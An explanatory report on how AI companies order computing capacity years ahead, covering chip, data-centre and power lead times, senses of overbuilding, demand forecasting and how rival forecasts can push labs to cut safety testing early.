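# Buying AI computing capacity years ahead: lead times, overbuilding and safety

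## The decision: ordering computing capacity before anyone knows what it will be worth

Companies that train and run large AI models need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and electricity to run them. They have to order all of this one to five years before they can use it. When a company places an order, it does not know how much capacity its customers will want on the delivery date, how good its own models will be by then, or how much capacity its rivals will have. A company that orders too little has to turn customers away and has less capacity left for research, while ordering far too much may bankrupt it.

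In late 2026, one of the two leading independent AI companies seemed to have ordered too much computing capacity and the other too little. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had committed to about $750 billion of capacity. Its run-rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November, flat for two months and nearly 20 per cent below the company's own outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had committed $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, and was still telling investors that customers wanted more than it could supply.

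### What compute consists of

In the AI industry, "compute" means computing capacity for AI. Its core is the AI chip, either a graphics processing unit (GPU) like those Nvidia sells or an equivalent such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), with fast, expensive memory built in close to the processor. The chips sit in racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack as a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips, and large chillers outside the building expel the heat. Networking equipment connects the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one model.

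The industry measures this capacity in gigawatts of electric power, because chips from different makers and years differ too much to add up, and a site can run only as many as its power supply allows. One gigawatt is about what the city of Seattle uses on average, and could power at most 10,000 of those Nvidia racks, or some 720,000 GPUs. The measure is rough, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Quoted figures also vary in whether they cover the computing equipment alone or the whole facility, which uses roughly 14 per cent more at a modern AI site because of cooling and electrical losses.

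Building one gigawatt of server capacity costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. With the purchase spread over the life of the equipment and running costs added, an owner-operator would spend $8.5 billion a year, according to a separate Epoch AI cost model. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the chips stay useful for three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

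AI companies use the same pool of chips for training, inference and research. Training produces a new model, inference runs a finished model for users, and research covers the experiments, synthetic data and trial runs that come before a final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) argue in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that this preparatory work takes more compute than the final runs do. Anthropic describes its compute to investors as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at most 27 per cent of that went on serving paying customers.

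Because training and inference share the same chips, a wrong demand forecast first changes how the company divides them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this early in 2026 in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In his toy model, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half for training and half for inference, which brings in $150 billion of revenue. If demand matches the plan, the lab makes $50 billion. If demand falls short, the lab loses money but uses the spare chips for research and trains stronger models. If demand exceeds the plan, inference takes up chips meant for research, and profits rise.

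### Who orders from whom

The most important buyers here are the frontier labs, which train the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab mostly use their parent companies' data centres. The labs that rent compute sign contracts with hyperscalers, which are very large cloud or platform companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, that build their own data centres. They also sign with neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips and often borrow to buy them.

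These landlords depend on their own chain of suppliers, which *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes. Cloud companies order chips from designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and complete servers from assemblers such as Dell. The designers order from manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, and the manufacturers buy their machines from firms such as ASML. Output cannot rise quickly when labs want more, because a few companies dominate most of these stages and a new chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars. Each company in the chain commits money based on its own guess about what its customers will want.

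Lenders pay for much of this computing capacity, sometimes through a company that exists only to own the equipment. In a $63 billion deal announced in October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new firm that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic.

The roles overlap a good deal. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's lab xAI, trains its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A supplier that competes with its customer learns part of what that customer has ordered, while the customer's other rivals have to guess.

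Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A lab that cannot use all its capacity may therefore find another user for the rest, if its contract allows this and the chips suit that user's work.

### Lead time, and why it turns rivals into a forecast

Lead time is the time between committing to computing capacity and being able to use it. Both the start and the end are imprecise, because a company may secure land long before it orders chips, and a large site opens building by building. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* defines it more broadly, as the time from planning a new model to deploying it, though these start and end points are also vague, as Epoch notes. Its estimates range from about half a year for buying chips to four or five years for building a new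 chip factory.

Anticipatory investment is spending that a company commits now based on a forecast of future demand or of its rivals' future strength. Every industry that builds anything does some of this, but it matters more in AI because sales grow so fast that a small error in timing becomes a huge error in quantity. When Amodei spoke to Patel, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, and he was choosing how much capacity to order for 2027. He said the company would go bankrupt if he ordered enough for that growth to continue and the growth came a year late.

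Long lead times prevent a cautious buyer from expanding in steps and checking the returns on each step before taking the next. Suppose a company orders once a year and waits two years for delivery. It will be placing its third order when its first batch of chips switches on, before any of them have earned revenue. The lag also keeps supply fixed when demand surges. Anthropic's accounts show its revenue per dollar of compute rising from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and the company linked the rise to having bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead of the surge in demand. Cheaper inference probably accounts for some of the gain, but part of it reflects customers arriving faster than Anthropic had planned for.

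The same delay changes how a company deals with competitors. If it could rent any number of chips tomorrow, it could wait until a rival's larger cluster was running, see whether the rival's models had improved, and then match it. By its own figures, OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If a competitor had ordered enough at the end of 2024 to match OpenAI's capacity at the time, and delivery had taken a year, it would have had under a third of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. With a two-year lead time, it would have ordered to match the 2023 figure and had about a tenth. To keep level, a competitor has to order enough to match the capacity it expects OpenAI to have on the delivery date, and OpenAI has to make the same sort of guess about its competitors.

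These guesses draw on some public evidence. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment of a large data centre, and builders file for permits. But Epoch AI notes that outsiders often cannot tell who is using the chips inside, and the user can change. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for itself. Anyone who had counted those chips towards xAI's future capacity would have overestimated xAI and underestimated Anthropic. A lab can also add capacity late by renting on short contracts, as Anthropic does when demand exceeds its capacity, though it pays more per unit.

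Amodei and Patel disagreed about how much a lab's order should depend on what it expects its rivals to buy. Amodei asked whether there is substantially more benefit to $1 trillion a year of compute than to $300 billion. Patel answered, "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is." For Patel, the value of a lab's compute depends on how much the other labs have. Amodei did not deny this and granted that there was some gain, but he replied that a competitor buying on that scale might go bankrupt first. He gave more weight to the chance that the biggest buyer has misjudged the timing.

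### Three senses of overbuilding

People who say that AI companies are overbuilding may mean any of three things.

- **Idle capacity** is capacity that turns out larger than its owner can use profitably. The chips need not be switched off. In Amodei's toy model a lab with too few customers keeps every chip busy with research and still loses money.
- **A planning error** is an order that was too large given what the company could have known when it placed it.
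- **Collective excess** is a total larger than is good for the firms together, or for society, even though each firm chose sensibly.

Idle capacity doesn't always mean that a lab planned badly. In an invented example, a lab pays $10 billion a year for each gigawatt and earns $30 billion a year from each gigawatt that customers fill. It is sure of filling one, but will fill a second only if a large customer signs, which it thinks is 50% likely. The second gigawatt has an expected revenue of $15 billion a year and costs $10 billion, so the lab orders it. If the customer then goes elsewhere, the second gigawatt sits idle, even though ordering it was a good decision given what the lab knew.

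If the lab's sales staff had instead put the chance of the customer signing at one in ten, the second gigawatt would have an expected revenue of $3 billion. Suppose the lab orders it anyway because its chief executive likes big announcements, and this time the customer signs. Every gigawatt earns back its cost, but the order was still a planning error because the expected revenue didn't justify it when the lab placed it.

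Collective excess takes a second lab. Say the two share a market worth $60 billion a year, and each needs one gigawatt to serve its half. A lab that orders a second gigawatt can train a better model and win over half of the other lab's customers, unless the other lab does the same. The annual profit of either lab, in billions of dollars, is then:

| | Other lab orders 1 GW | Other lab orders 2 GW |
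| --- | --- | --- |
| **This lab orders 1 GW** | 20 | 5 |
| **This lab orders 2 GW** | 25 | 10 |

Each lab does better by ordering two gigawatts, whatever the other lab does. Both therefore order two and make $10 billion each, when they could have made $20 billion each if both had ordered one. Neither lab misjudged anything, and the extra capacity is not idle, since each lab's second gigawatt costs $10 billion and protects $15 billion of revenue. Society may not be worse off. If the better models are worth at least another $20 billion to the people who use them, that gain covers the $20 billion the labs jointly give up, and the capacity is excessive only from the labs' point of view.

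Whether OpenAI will have idle capacity is a separate question from whether it made a planning error, and the two need different evidence. OpenAI's flat sales in the autumn of 2026 are relevant to the first question. To show a planning error, a critic would need to know what OpenAI's forecasters could reasonably have believed when it signed for the capacity.

### Premature safety trade-offs

A forecast can also affect how carefully a company develops its models. A safeguard here is anything a lab does to make its models safer that takes time or compute, or reduces sales, such as testing a model before release or setting chips aside for safety research. Yeni Şafak reported in *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* that Anthropic had told investors its safeguards could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi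 Mowshowitz interpreted the same prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unilaterally and expects to lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors.

A lab makes a premature safety trade-off when it gives up a safeguard because of a forecast about rivals or revenue that may prove wrong. For example, a lab might plan eight weeks of testing, then cut it to two after hearing that a competitor will release a strong model in March. If the competitor delays its release until the autumn, the lab has lost six weeks of testing without gaining anything it needed. Dropping a test because it never caught anything is not a trade-off. Cutting tests after a competitor has already taken the lab's customers may be just as bad as cutting them on a forecast, but it is not premature, because the lab is responding to something that has happened.

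Does anticipation cause overbuilding, and if so, in which of the three senses? Does it cause premature safety trade-offs? Answering either question requires a comparison with the same companies, equally ambitious and equally afraid of one another, in a world where chips arrive a week after the order. If they would still buy too much or test too little, long lead times are not the cause. The second question is harder because a lab must order chips years ahead or go without them, but it can usually shorten a test at a few days' notice. Anyone who says lead times cause early cuts to safeguards has to explain why a lab would not wait to see what its rivals do.

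## Dating the orders: how long chips, buildings and power take

A company can rent a few hundred AI chips within days, while a new chip factory takes up to five years to reach full output. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the waits according to how much a lab was investing:

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | about zero |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
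| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Larger orders take longer because they exhaust one source of supply after another. A lab that wants a thousand chips can use cloud companies' spare capacity. A lab that wants hundreds of thousands usually needs a new building, and an order for tens of millions would require more chip factories. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. By late 2026, waits for power equipment were much longer than these estimates.

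### Chips, memory and chip factories

Renting is quick only when someone has already installed the chips and can spare them. Spare chips became harder to find in 2026, and by May the price of an hour on a GPU had risen about 30 per cent that year, according to Epoch AI. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, which is more than it spent on compute in 2025.

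A lab that buys chips in bulk waits tens of weeks for delivery. Meta once needed six months to add 10,000 chips. The chips must then be installed in racks and networked, which took the neocloud CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for six weeks to six months between a chip's sale and its first use. Because sales are growing fast, even a short lag means that a large share of the world's chips are not yet in use. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, of which Epoch AI thinks 12 to 16 million were running.

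The half-year wait also depends on the chip designer having secured its parts. One is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. SK hynix, a large Korean producer, had agreed its 2026 sales of this memory with major customers by October 2025 and expected supply to stay tight in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). Another constraint is advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. t.media reported that demand for TSMC's version is growing about 80 per cent a year and that the company is trying to triple its capacity.

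More chips eventually require more factories. According to SemiWiki, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". Refitting an existing factory takes about two years, because the Dutch firm ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver the main machines and the factory must then install and tune them. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that TSMC's next factories for its 3-nanometre chips will start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half and in Japan in 2028. A factory that TSMC approved at the end of 2026 would add little output before 2029.

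### Buildings

Epoch AI found that large AI data centres took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, using projected dates for some sites. It dates the start from permits or from the first land clearing visible in satellite images, so the range excludes time spent finding land and winning approvals. The whole process, from buying the land to delivering the building, can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

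Large sites open in stages. Construction at Abilene, Texas, the flagship of OpenAI's Stargate programme, began in the second quarter of 2024. Two years later, four of the eight buildings were running, with a combined 0.6 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Epoch AI allows 150 days after a building has its roof for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Abilene employs more than 5,000 workers, and the essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout* suggests that labour may become the most acute shortage, because the supply of electricians can't be increased the way equipment production can.

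The famous exception is Colossus 1, which xAI completed in 122 days. It used an existing warehouse and initially held about 100,000 chips, which need only a fraction of a gigawatt. For the much larger Colossus 2, xAI projected 12 months. In April 2026, about 13 months into the project, Epoch AI estimated that the site had the equivalent of 560,000 H100s, which would be around two-thirds of a gigawatt at Abilene's ratio of power to computing. That is still very fast. A company with money and a suitable existing building can evidently cut a year or more from construction, but Colossus is poor evidence for how quickly anyone can build a gigawatt data center on empty land.

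### Power

The longest waits are for electricity. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection at seven to ten years in several American metropolitan areas. The queue includes projects that nobody will build. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. The operator has to study speculative requests as well as serious ones, although Texas law now requires applicants to prove they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for the study.

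A connection also needs transformers, which step the grid's high voltage down to a level the site can use. Several large manufacturers have filled their order books for three to four years on their main lines, and one small component of large transformers takes three to five years by itself. TechTarget's *Beautiful insanity* quotes the founder of a fibre-optics company who puts transformers at five to eight years, but he doesn't make them, and the manufacturers' backlogs are better evidence. New plants take years to add supply. Hitachi Energy announced one in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028.

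A site can avoid the grid queue by generating its own electricity from gas, as at least three of the seven US Stargate sites plan to do, but if it uses turbines, it has to wait for those. In July 2026 GE Vernova (2026), one of the main manufacturers, had 116 gigawatts under contract, nearly six years of output at its current rate. It expected to end the year mostly sold out through 2030 and to have sold more than half of its 2031 output. By December it was selling turbines for 2030 to 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. Jaffe (2026) reported that its competitors Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi have backlogs of 69 and 35 gigawatts. GE Vernova plans to raise annual output from 20 gigawatts to 30 by 2030, but data centres account for only about a fifth of what it has under contract, and AI companies have to compete with electric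 utilities for turbines.

Buyers lengthen these queues. Robin Olds, a Cisco sales manager, told a trade conference in 2026 that hyperscalers were buying more equipment than they needed. Buyers who expect a shortage have a reason to order early and order extra, which makes the next customer wait longer.

### Why longer waits have not slowed the build-out

In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that lengthening lead times would slow the growth of compute. It argued that because nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, investors would rather grow in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see the returns from each step before paying for the next. Each step takes longer to build than the last, so investors wait longer for the returns and decide on the next step later. OpenAI's compute, measured in dollars, was then growing about 2.2-fold a year and would have reached a trillion dollars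 around 2030 at that pace. Epoch AI estimated that the accumulated delays would push that date to about 2035.

The slowdown has hardly appeared so far. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend about three times as much, $50 billion, in 2026. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it has more than tripled each year. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with signs of further slowing that are not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, after tripling during 2025. The difference may be an early sign of slowing or may come from how Epoch AI measured the two periods.

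Long lead times made buyers rely more on forecasts, although Epoch AI had expected them to become more cautious. OpenAI ordered more capacity before it knew what its first 1.9 gigawatts would earn. By the end of April 2026, four months after reaching that capacity, it had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). When orders overlap like this, a long lead time delays each delivery without reducing the rate of growth. Epoch AI had acknowledged that investors might find ways to judge returns before deployment, and the sales boom of early 2026 gave them a reason to commit sooner.

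Growth may still slow, because leading labs have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry, whose factories have some of the longest lead times.

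### Working back from January 2029

Suppose a lab wants a new one-gigawatt site running at full capacity in January 2029. The table below counts back from that date. Transformers and turbines need to be on site by July 2028 to leave six months for installation and testing. The safe date uses the long end of each lead-time range, and the latest date uses the short end. For chip factories, the dates assume full output by January 2028, a year before the site opens.

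| Input | Lead time | Safe date | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid connection in a crowded metropolitan area | 7–10 years | January 2019 | January 2022 |
| New chip factory | 3–5 years | January 2023 | January 2025 |
| Large transformers | 3–4 years | July 2024 | July 2025 |
| Land | can exceed 4 years | before January 2025 | before construction starts |
| Start of construction | 1–3.6 years | mid-2025 | January 2028 |
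| Upgraded chip factory | about 2 years | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| New gas turbines | delivery in 2030–32 if ordered now | passed | passed |
| Switchgear and similar equipment | more than 1 year | early 2027 | mid-2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory | agreed the autumn before, as SK hynix did for 2026 | October 2027 | October 2027 |
| AI chips | 6 months, plus 6 weeks to 6 months to install | January 2028 | May 2028 |

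A lab with an empty field and no equipment on order in early December 2026 is therefore already late. Real projects fit this timeline fairly well. Construction at five of the Stargate sites began between mid-2025 and early 2026, and all five were due for completion in the last quarter of 2028.

The critical path is the chain of steps that determines the earliest possible opening date. For a new site, it runs through the power supply. Faster chip delivery would not help a site without electricity open sooner, but a spare turbine or an existing grid connection could save years. That is why developers now sell land with a grid connection, and why large companies hold many sites at once. A lab that starts late can also take over a project from someone else. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft has taken the adjacent 900-megawatt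 site, which Epoch AI's data show reaching full size in November 2027.

The orders that must be placed first are mostly the smaller ones. A gigawatt of capacity costs roughly $44 billion, of which about $30 billion is computing hardware, and most of that hardware can be ordered as late as a year before opening. Early spending goes on land, permits, engineering and deposits. Knuhtsen and colleagues heard that buyers of on-site power systems now usually pay 10 to 15 per cent in advance to hold a place in the queue. A company can therefore keep open the option of a gigawatt in 2029 for a small part of the full price, and decide on the chips in late 2027, when it knows much more about demand.

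This flexibility has limits. GE Vernova has already collected more than half the price of nearly 8 gigawatts of equipment for a SoftBank project in Ohio, though it expects shipments to increase substantially only in 2028 and 2029. The building's design also depends on the chips, because each generation has different power and cooling requirements. Core Scientific, which builds data centres for CoreWeave, had to redesign part of its infrastructure for Nvidia's GB200 generation and gave this as one reason for delays. A lab that rents may also have to commit to the whole gigawatt before its landlord starts construction. In that case, the landlord can still delay buying chips, but the lab has already promised to pay.

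### Chips age faster than buildings

Data-centre buildings, transformers and grid connections can last for decades, but AI chips lose much of their economic value within a few years, even if they still work, because newer chips do the same job for less. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar has bought about 30 per cent more computing power each year. On that trend, a buyer could match a chip's performance for 77 per cent of its original price after one year, 46 per cent after three and 27 per cent after five.

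The actual decline is less regular. When GPU rents rose in 2026, owners of old chips could charge more for them because customers were short of chips of any kind. A surplus would lower rents, and owners of old chips would also face competition from better ones.

The harm from ordering too much therefore depends on what was ordered. If demand arrives three years late, a company can still use its spare land and grid connection, perhaps with better chips than it first planned to buy. If it had bought the chips too, they would by then be worth less than half their purchase price. Power plants can still be useful after their original purpose is gone. The owner of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant from the 1970s, is reopening it to supply AI data centres.

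### Late buildings

In the spring of 2026, several news outlets claimed that half of the US data-centre capacity planned for that year faced delay or cancellation. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the claim came from a Bloomberg article based on data from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 gigawatts to open in 2026 but counted only 5 under construction.

Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that the count was far too low. Using satellite images, they found that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They also argued that most of the projects in doubt never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026 because they lacked permits, financing or equipment. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for hyperscalers' own North American sites by about 1 per cent, and its forecast for space they lease by less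 than 5 per cent.

SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in defending them, but figures from another data vendor, SynMax, also support them. Nearly 600 projects, totalling more than 30 gigawatts, had been announced for 2026. SynMax now expects about 200 to open that year, totalling around 10 gigawatts. Most of the announced projects would miss the year, yet the expected total is still twice what Sightline found under construction. The "half" claim is of little use in judging a well-funded site that already has land, power and equipment. However, conditions worsened after the rebuttal appeared in June. By October lenders had become more reluctant, and at least 47 large projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked during the year, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*.

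Even serious projects run late. In New Jersey, a developer promised the neocloud Nebius a first 50 megawatts in four months. Suppliers delivered late, cooling equipment took longer to install than the shell took to build, and SemiAnalysis estimates the job needed 10 or 11 months. That was still quick by the industry's standards, but a customer who had planned around the promise would have received the capacity about half a year late.

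The Stargate site in New Mexico shows how one missing input can delay everything else. Its developers first planned to use gas turbines but could not get air permits in time, so in April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells. These also need gas, but the state had refused the only planned pipeline a route across public land, and in May the federal energy regulator began a full review of the pipeline. In June Oracle still told investors it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029.

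A delay like that can leave a buyer with chips and nowhere to run them. If Oracle had timed its chip orders for early 2027, the chips could have sat in storage for about two years and lost some 40 per cent of their value, based on Epoch AI's trend. The buyer could try to move them to another site, but that site would need spare power and the right cooling, and both are scarce for the same reasons the first site is late. Even a six-month delay would cost the owner of a gigawatt's worth of chips about $3.7 billion in lost value, before interest and lost sales.

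An empty building costs much less than idle chips. If everything apart from the computing hardware costs $14 billion and lasts 20 years, six months of idleness wastes about $350 million, roughly a tenth of the loss on the chips. A careful buyer would therefore finish the building early and bring in the chips as late as possible.

Small risks of delay add up, because a site can open only when its last input arrives. If five inputs each have a 90 per cent chance of being on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all five are on time is only 59 per cent. Waiting for the roof before ordering chips would itself cause a delay. Fitting out the building takes about 150 days and chip delivery about six months, so the racks would stand empty for at least a month. The buyer therefore has to order before the roof is on, and earlier still if the memory makers have already sold the next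 year's output.

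## Forecasting demand and rivals at the delivery date

A lab that orders capacity in December 2026 for use in 2028 has to estimate how much of it customers will use and what they will pay. The compute they need is the number of tasks they give the lab's models multiplied by the compute per task, and revenue is that number of tasks multiplied by the price per task. The number of tasks depends on how good the lab's models are, how fast customers adopt them and what rivals offer by then.

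Errors in these estimates multiply. Suppose a lab estimates its 2028 computing needs by multiplying four guesses: the number of customers in the market, the tasks each will hand to AI, the lab's share of those tasks and the compute per task. If each guess is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, but the estimate is still typically off by a factor of four. If all four guesses are half the true figure, the lab orders a sixteenth of what it needs.

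Model quality is hard to forecast because the models that will use the new capacity do not exist yet. Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so a lab ordering two years ahead is relying on models several generations away. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". Even a finished model may go unreleased and earn nothing. OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding that the model failed its safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*.

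Good models also take time to bring in customers. Dario Amodei told Patel that individual developers and startups adopt a product like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months before a large food company does, because the large company needs legal, security and compliance approval first. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), by a columnist who works with large businesses, reports that many of them still run a handful of agents and tasks that older models could already do. Customers can also leave quickly. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage and little from regular subscriptions.

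### The cone of uncertainty

At the New York Times's DealBook Summit on 3 December 2025, Amodei called the range of possible outcomes a "cone of uncertainty", because it widens the further ahead a company has to look. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and was heading for a run-rate of $8 billion to $10 billion. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, Amodei did not know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion, yet he already had to decide how much compute to buy for 2027.

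His figures show how a longer lead time widens the range of possible revenue. They imply that revenue grows twofold to fivefold a year from $10 billion. If the same uncertainty continues for a second year, revenue ends up between $40 billion and $250 billion. A buyer who could get chips in six months would face a range of only about $14 billion to $22 billion.

Amodei said that Anthropic's margins determine how much of the range of possible outcomes it can survive. If a lab expects each dollar of compute to bring in three dollars of revenue, it can lose two-thirds of that revenue and still pay for the compute. A lab expecting $1.25 can lose only a fifth. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* reported that Anthropic tried to buy an amount it could pay for even in the "10th percentile" scenario, where only one in ten outcomes would be worse.

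Amodei is much less certain about revenue than about the technology. He told Patel there was a 90 per cent chance that within ten years there would be large numbers of AI systems as able as Nobel Prize winners, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". His hunch was that it would take one to three years. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. He compared this delay with the time vaccines take to reach people. The Covid vaccine took a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio 50 years after they got a vaccine for it.

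Patel told Amodei that this caution seemed to fit a belief that the trillions were ten years away. He argued that a person who expects Nobel-level AI in ten years can sensibly buy compute in moderation, but a person who expects it in one to three should want the biggest data centre available. If banks and drug companies were slow to adopt such AI, the lab could use it to start companies or do AI research.

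Amodei disagreed and said it was hard to see how the trillions would not arrive before 2030. He said the AI industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year. By 2029 it might be building 300 gigawatts, which at $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt comes to several trillion dollars a year. Patel noted that this figure was for the whole industry. It doesn't explain why a lab with Amodei's beliefs would not try to get a larger share.

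Cash flow is the better defence of Amodei's position. A lab must pay its landlord every month, but a drug that an AI discovers in 2027 may earn nothing until 2029 or later. Even someone who expects powerful AI very soon can therefore have reason to buy cautiously, if nobody will lend enough to cover the gap. Patel's argument is stronger where the lab itself is the customer. If more compute let AI speed up AI research, the lab could use every chip whatever the food companies did. Amodei answered that extra research spending brings much smaller gains beyond about $50 billion a year, but Patel doubted that this would hold for AI geniuses. Their disagreement about how much to buy depends largely on how long lenders would wait and how fast the returns to research diminish, neither of which they could measure in February 2026.

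Anthropic has since committed far more money, which brings it closer to what Patel was urging. But its run-rate revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April 2026, when it announced a large deal with Google and Broadcom, so a buyer following Amodei's original reasoning would also have ordered more.

### Cheaper tasks can mean fewer chips or more

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a five- to tenfold annual fall, and cited earlier work that found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one mathematics test and a 3.2-fold fall on another. Because the rate varies this much between tests, a lab can't apply a single rate to everything it sells.

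The effect on demand for chips depends on how much more customers use AI when it gets cheaper, which economists express as a price elasticity. With an elasticity of *e*, a 13-fold fall in price multiplies usage by 13 to the power *e* and total spending by 13 to the power *e* − 1.

| Elasticity | Usage after a 13-fold price fall | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.6 times as much | falls to 28 per cent |
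| 1 | 13 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 47 times as much | 3.6 times as much |

If prices fell only because models needed less compute per task, the compute needed would change by the same factor as total spending. A lab that guessed 1.5 when the truth was 0.5 would then order 13 times as much compute as it needed. But some of the fall probably comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, which don't change the compute per task, so the need for compute would be higher than the table suggests.

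In early 2026, demand for compute rose as AI became cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. One reason, Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia argued in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), is that an AI agent calls a model many times to complete a single task. Anthropic offers investors an example from its own business. It cut the price of a model launched in November 2025, and quarterly revenue growth then rose from 48 to 132 per cent. But use of Claude Code was growing quickly at about the same time, so the price cut doesn't account for all of the increase.

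OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September. By October, OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, though usage may well have kept rising, since flat revenue at lower prices means more tasks. This is a problem for a lab that has agreed to pay a fixed price for its chips, because the chips are busy but earn less. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told Yeni Şafak that even a 90 per cent price cut would not shrink total AI spending while usage kept growing at its current pace. Usage would have to grow tenfold to make up for a cut that size.

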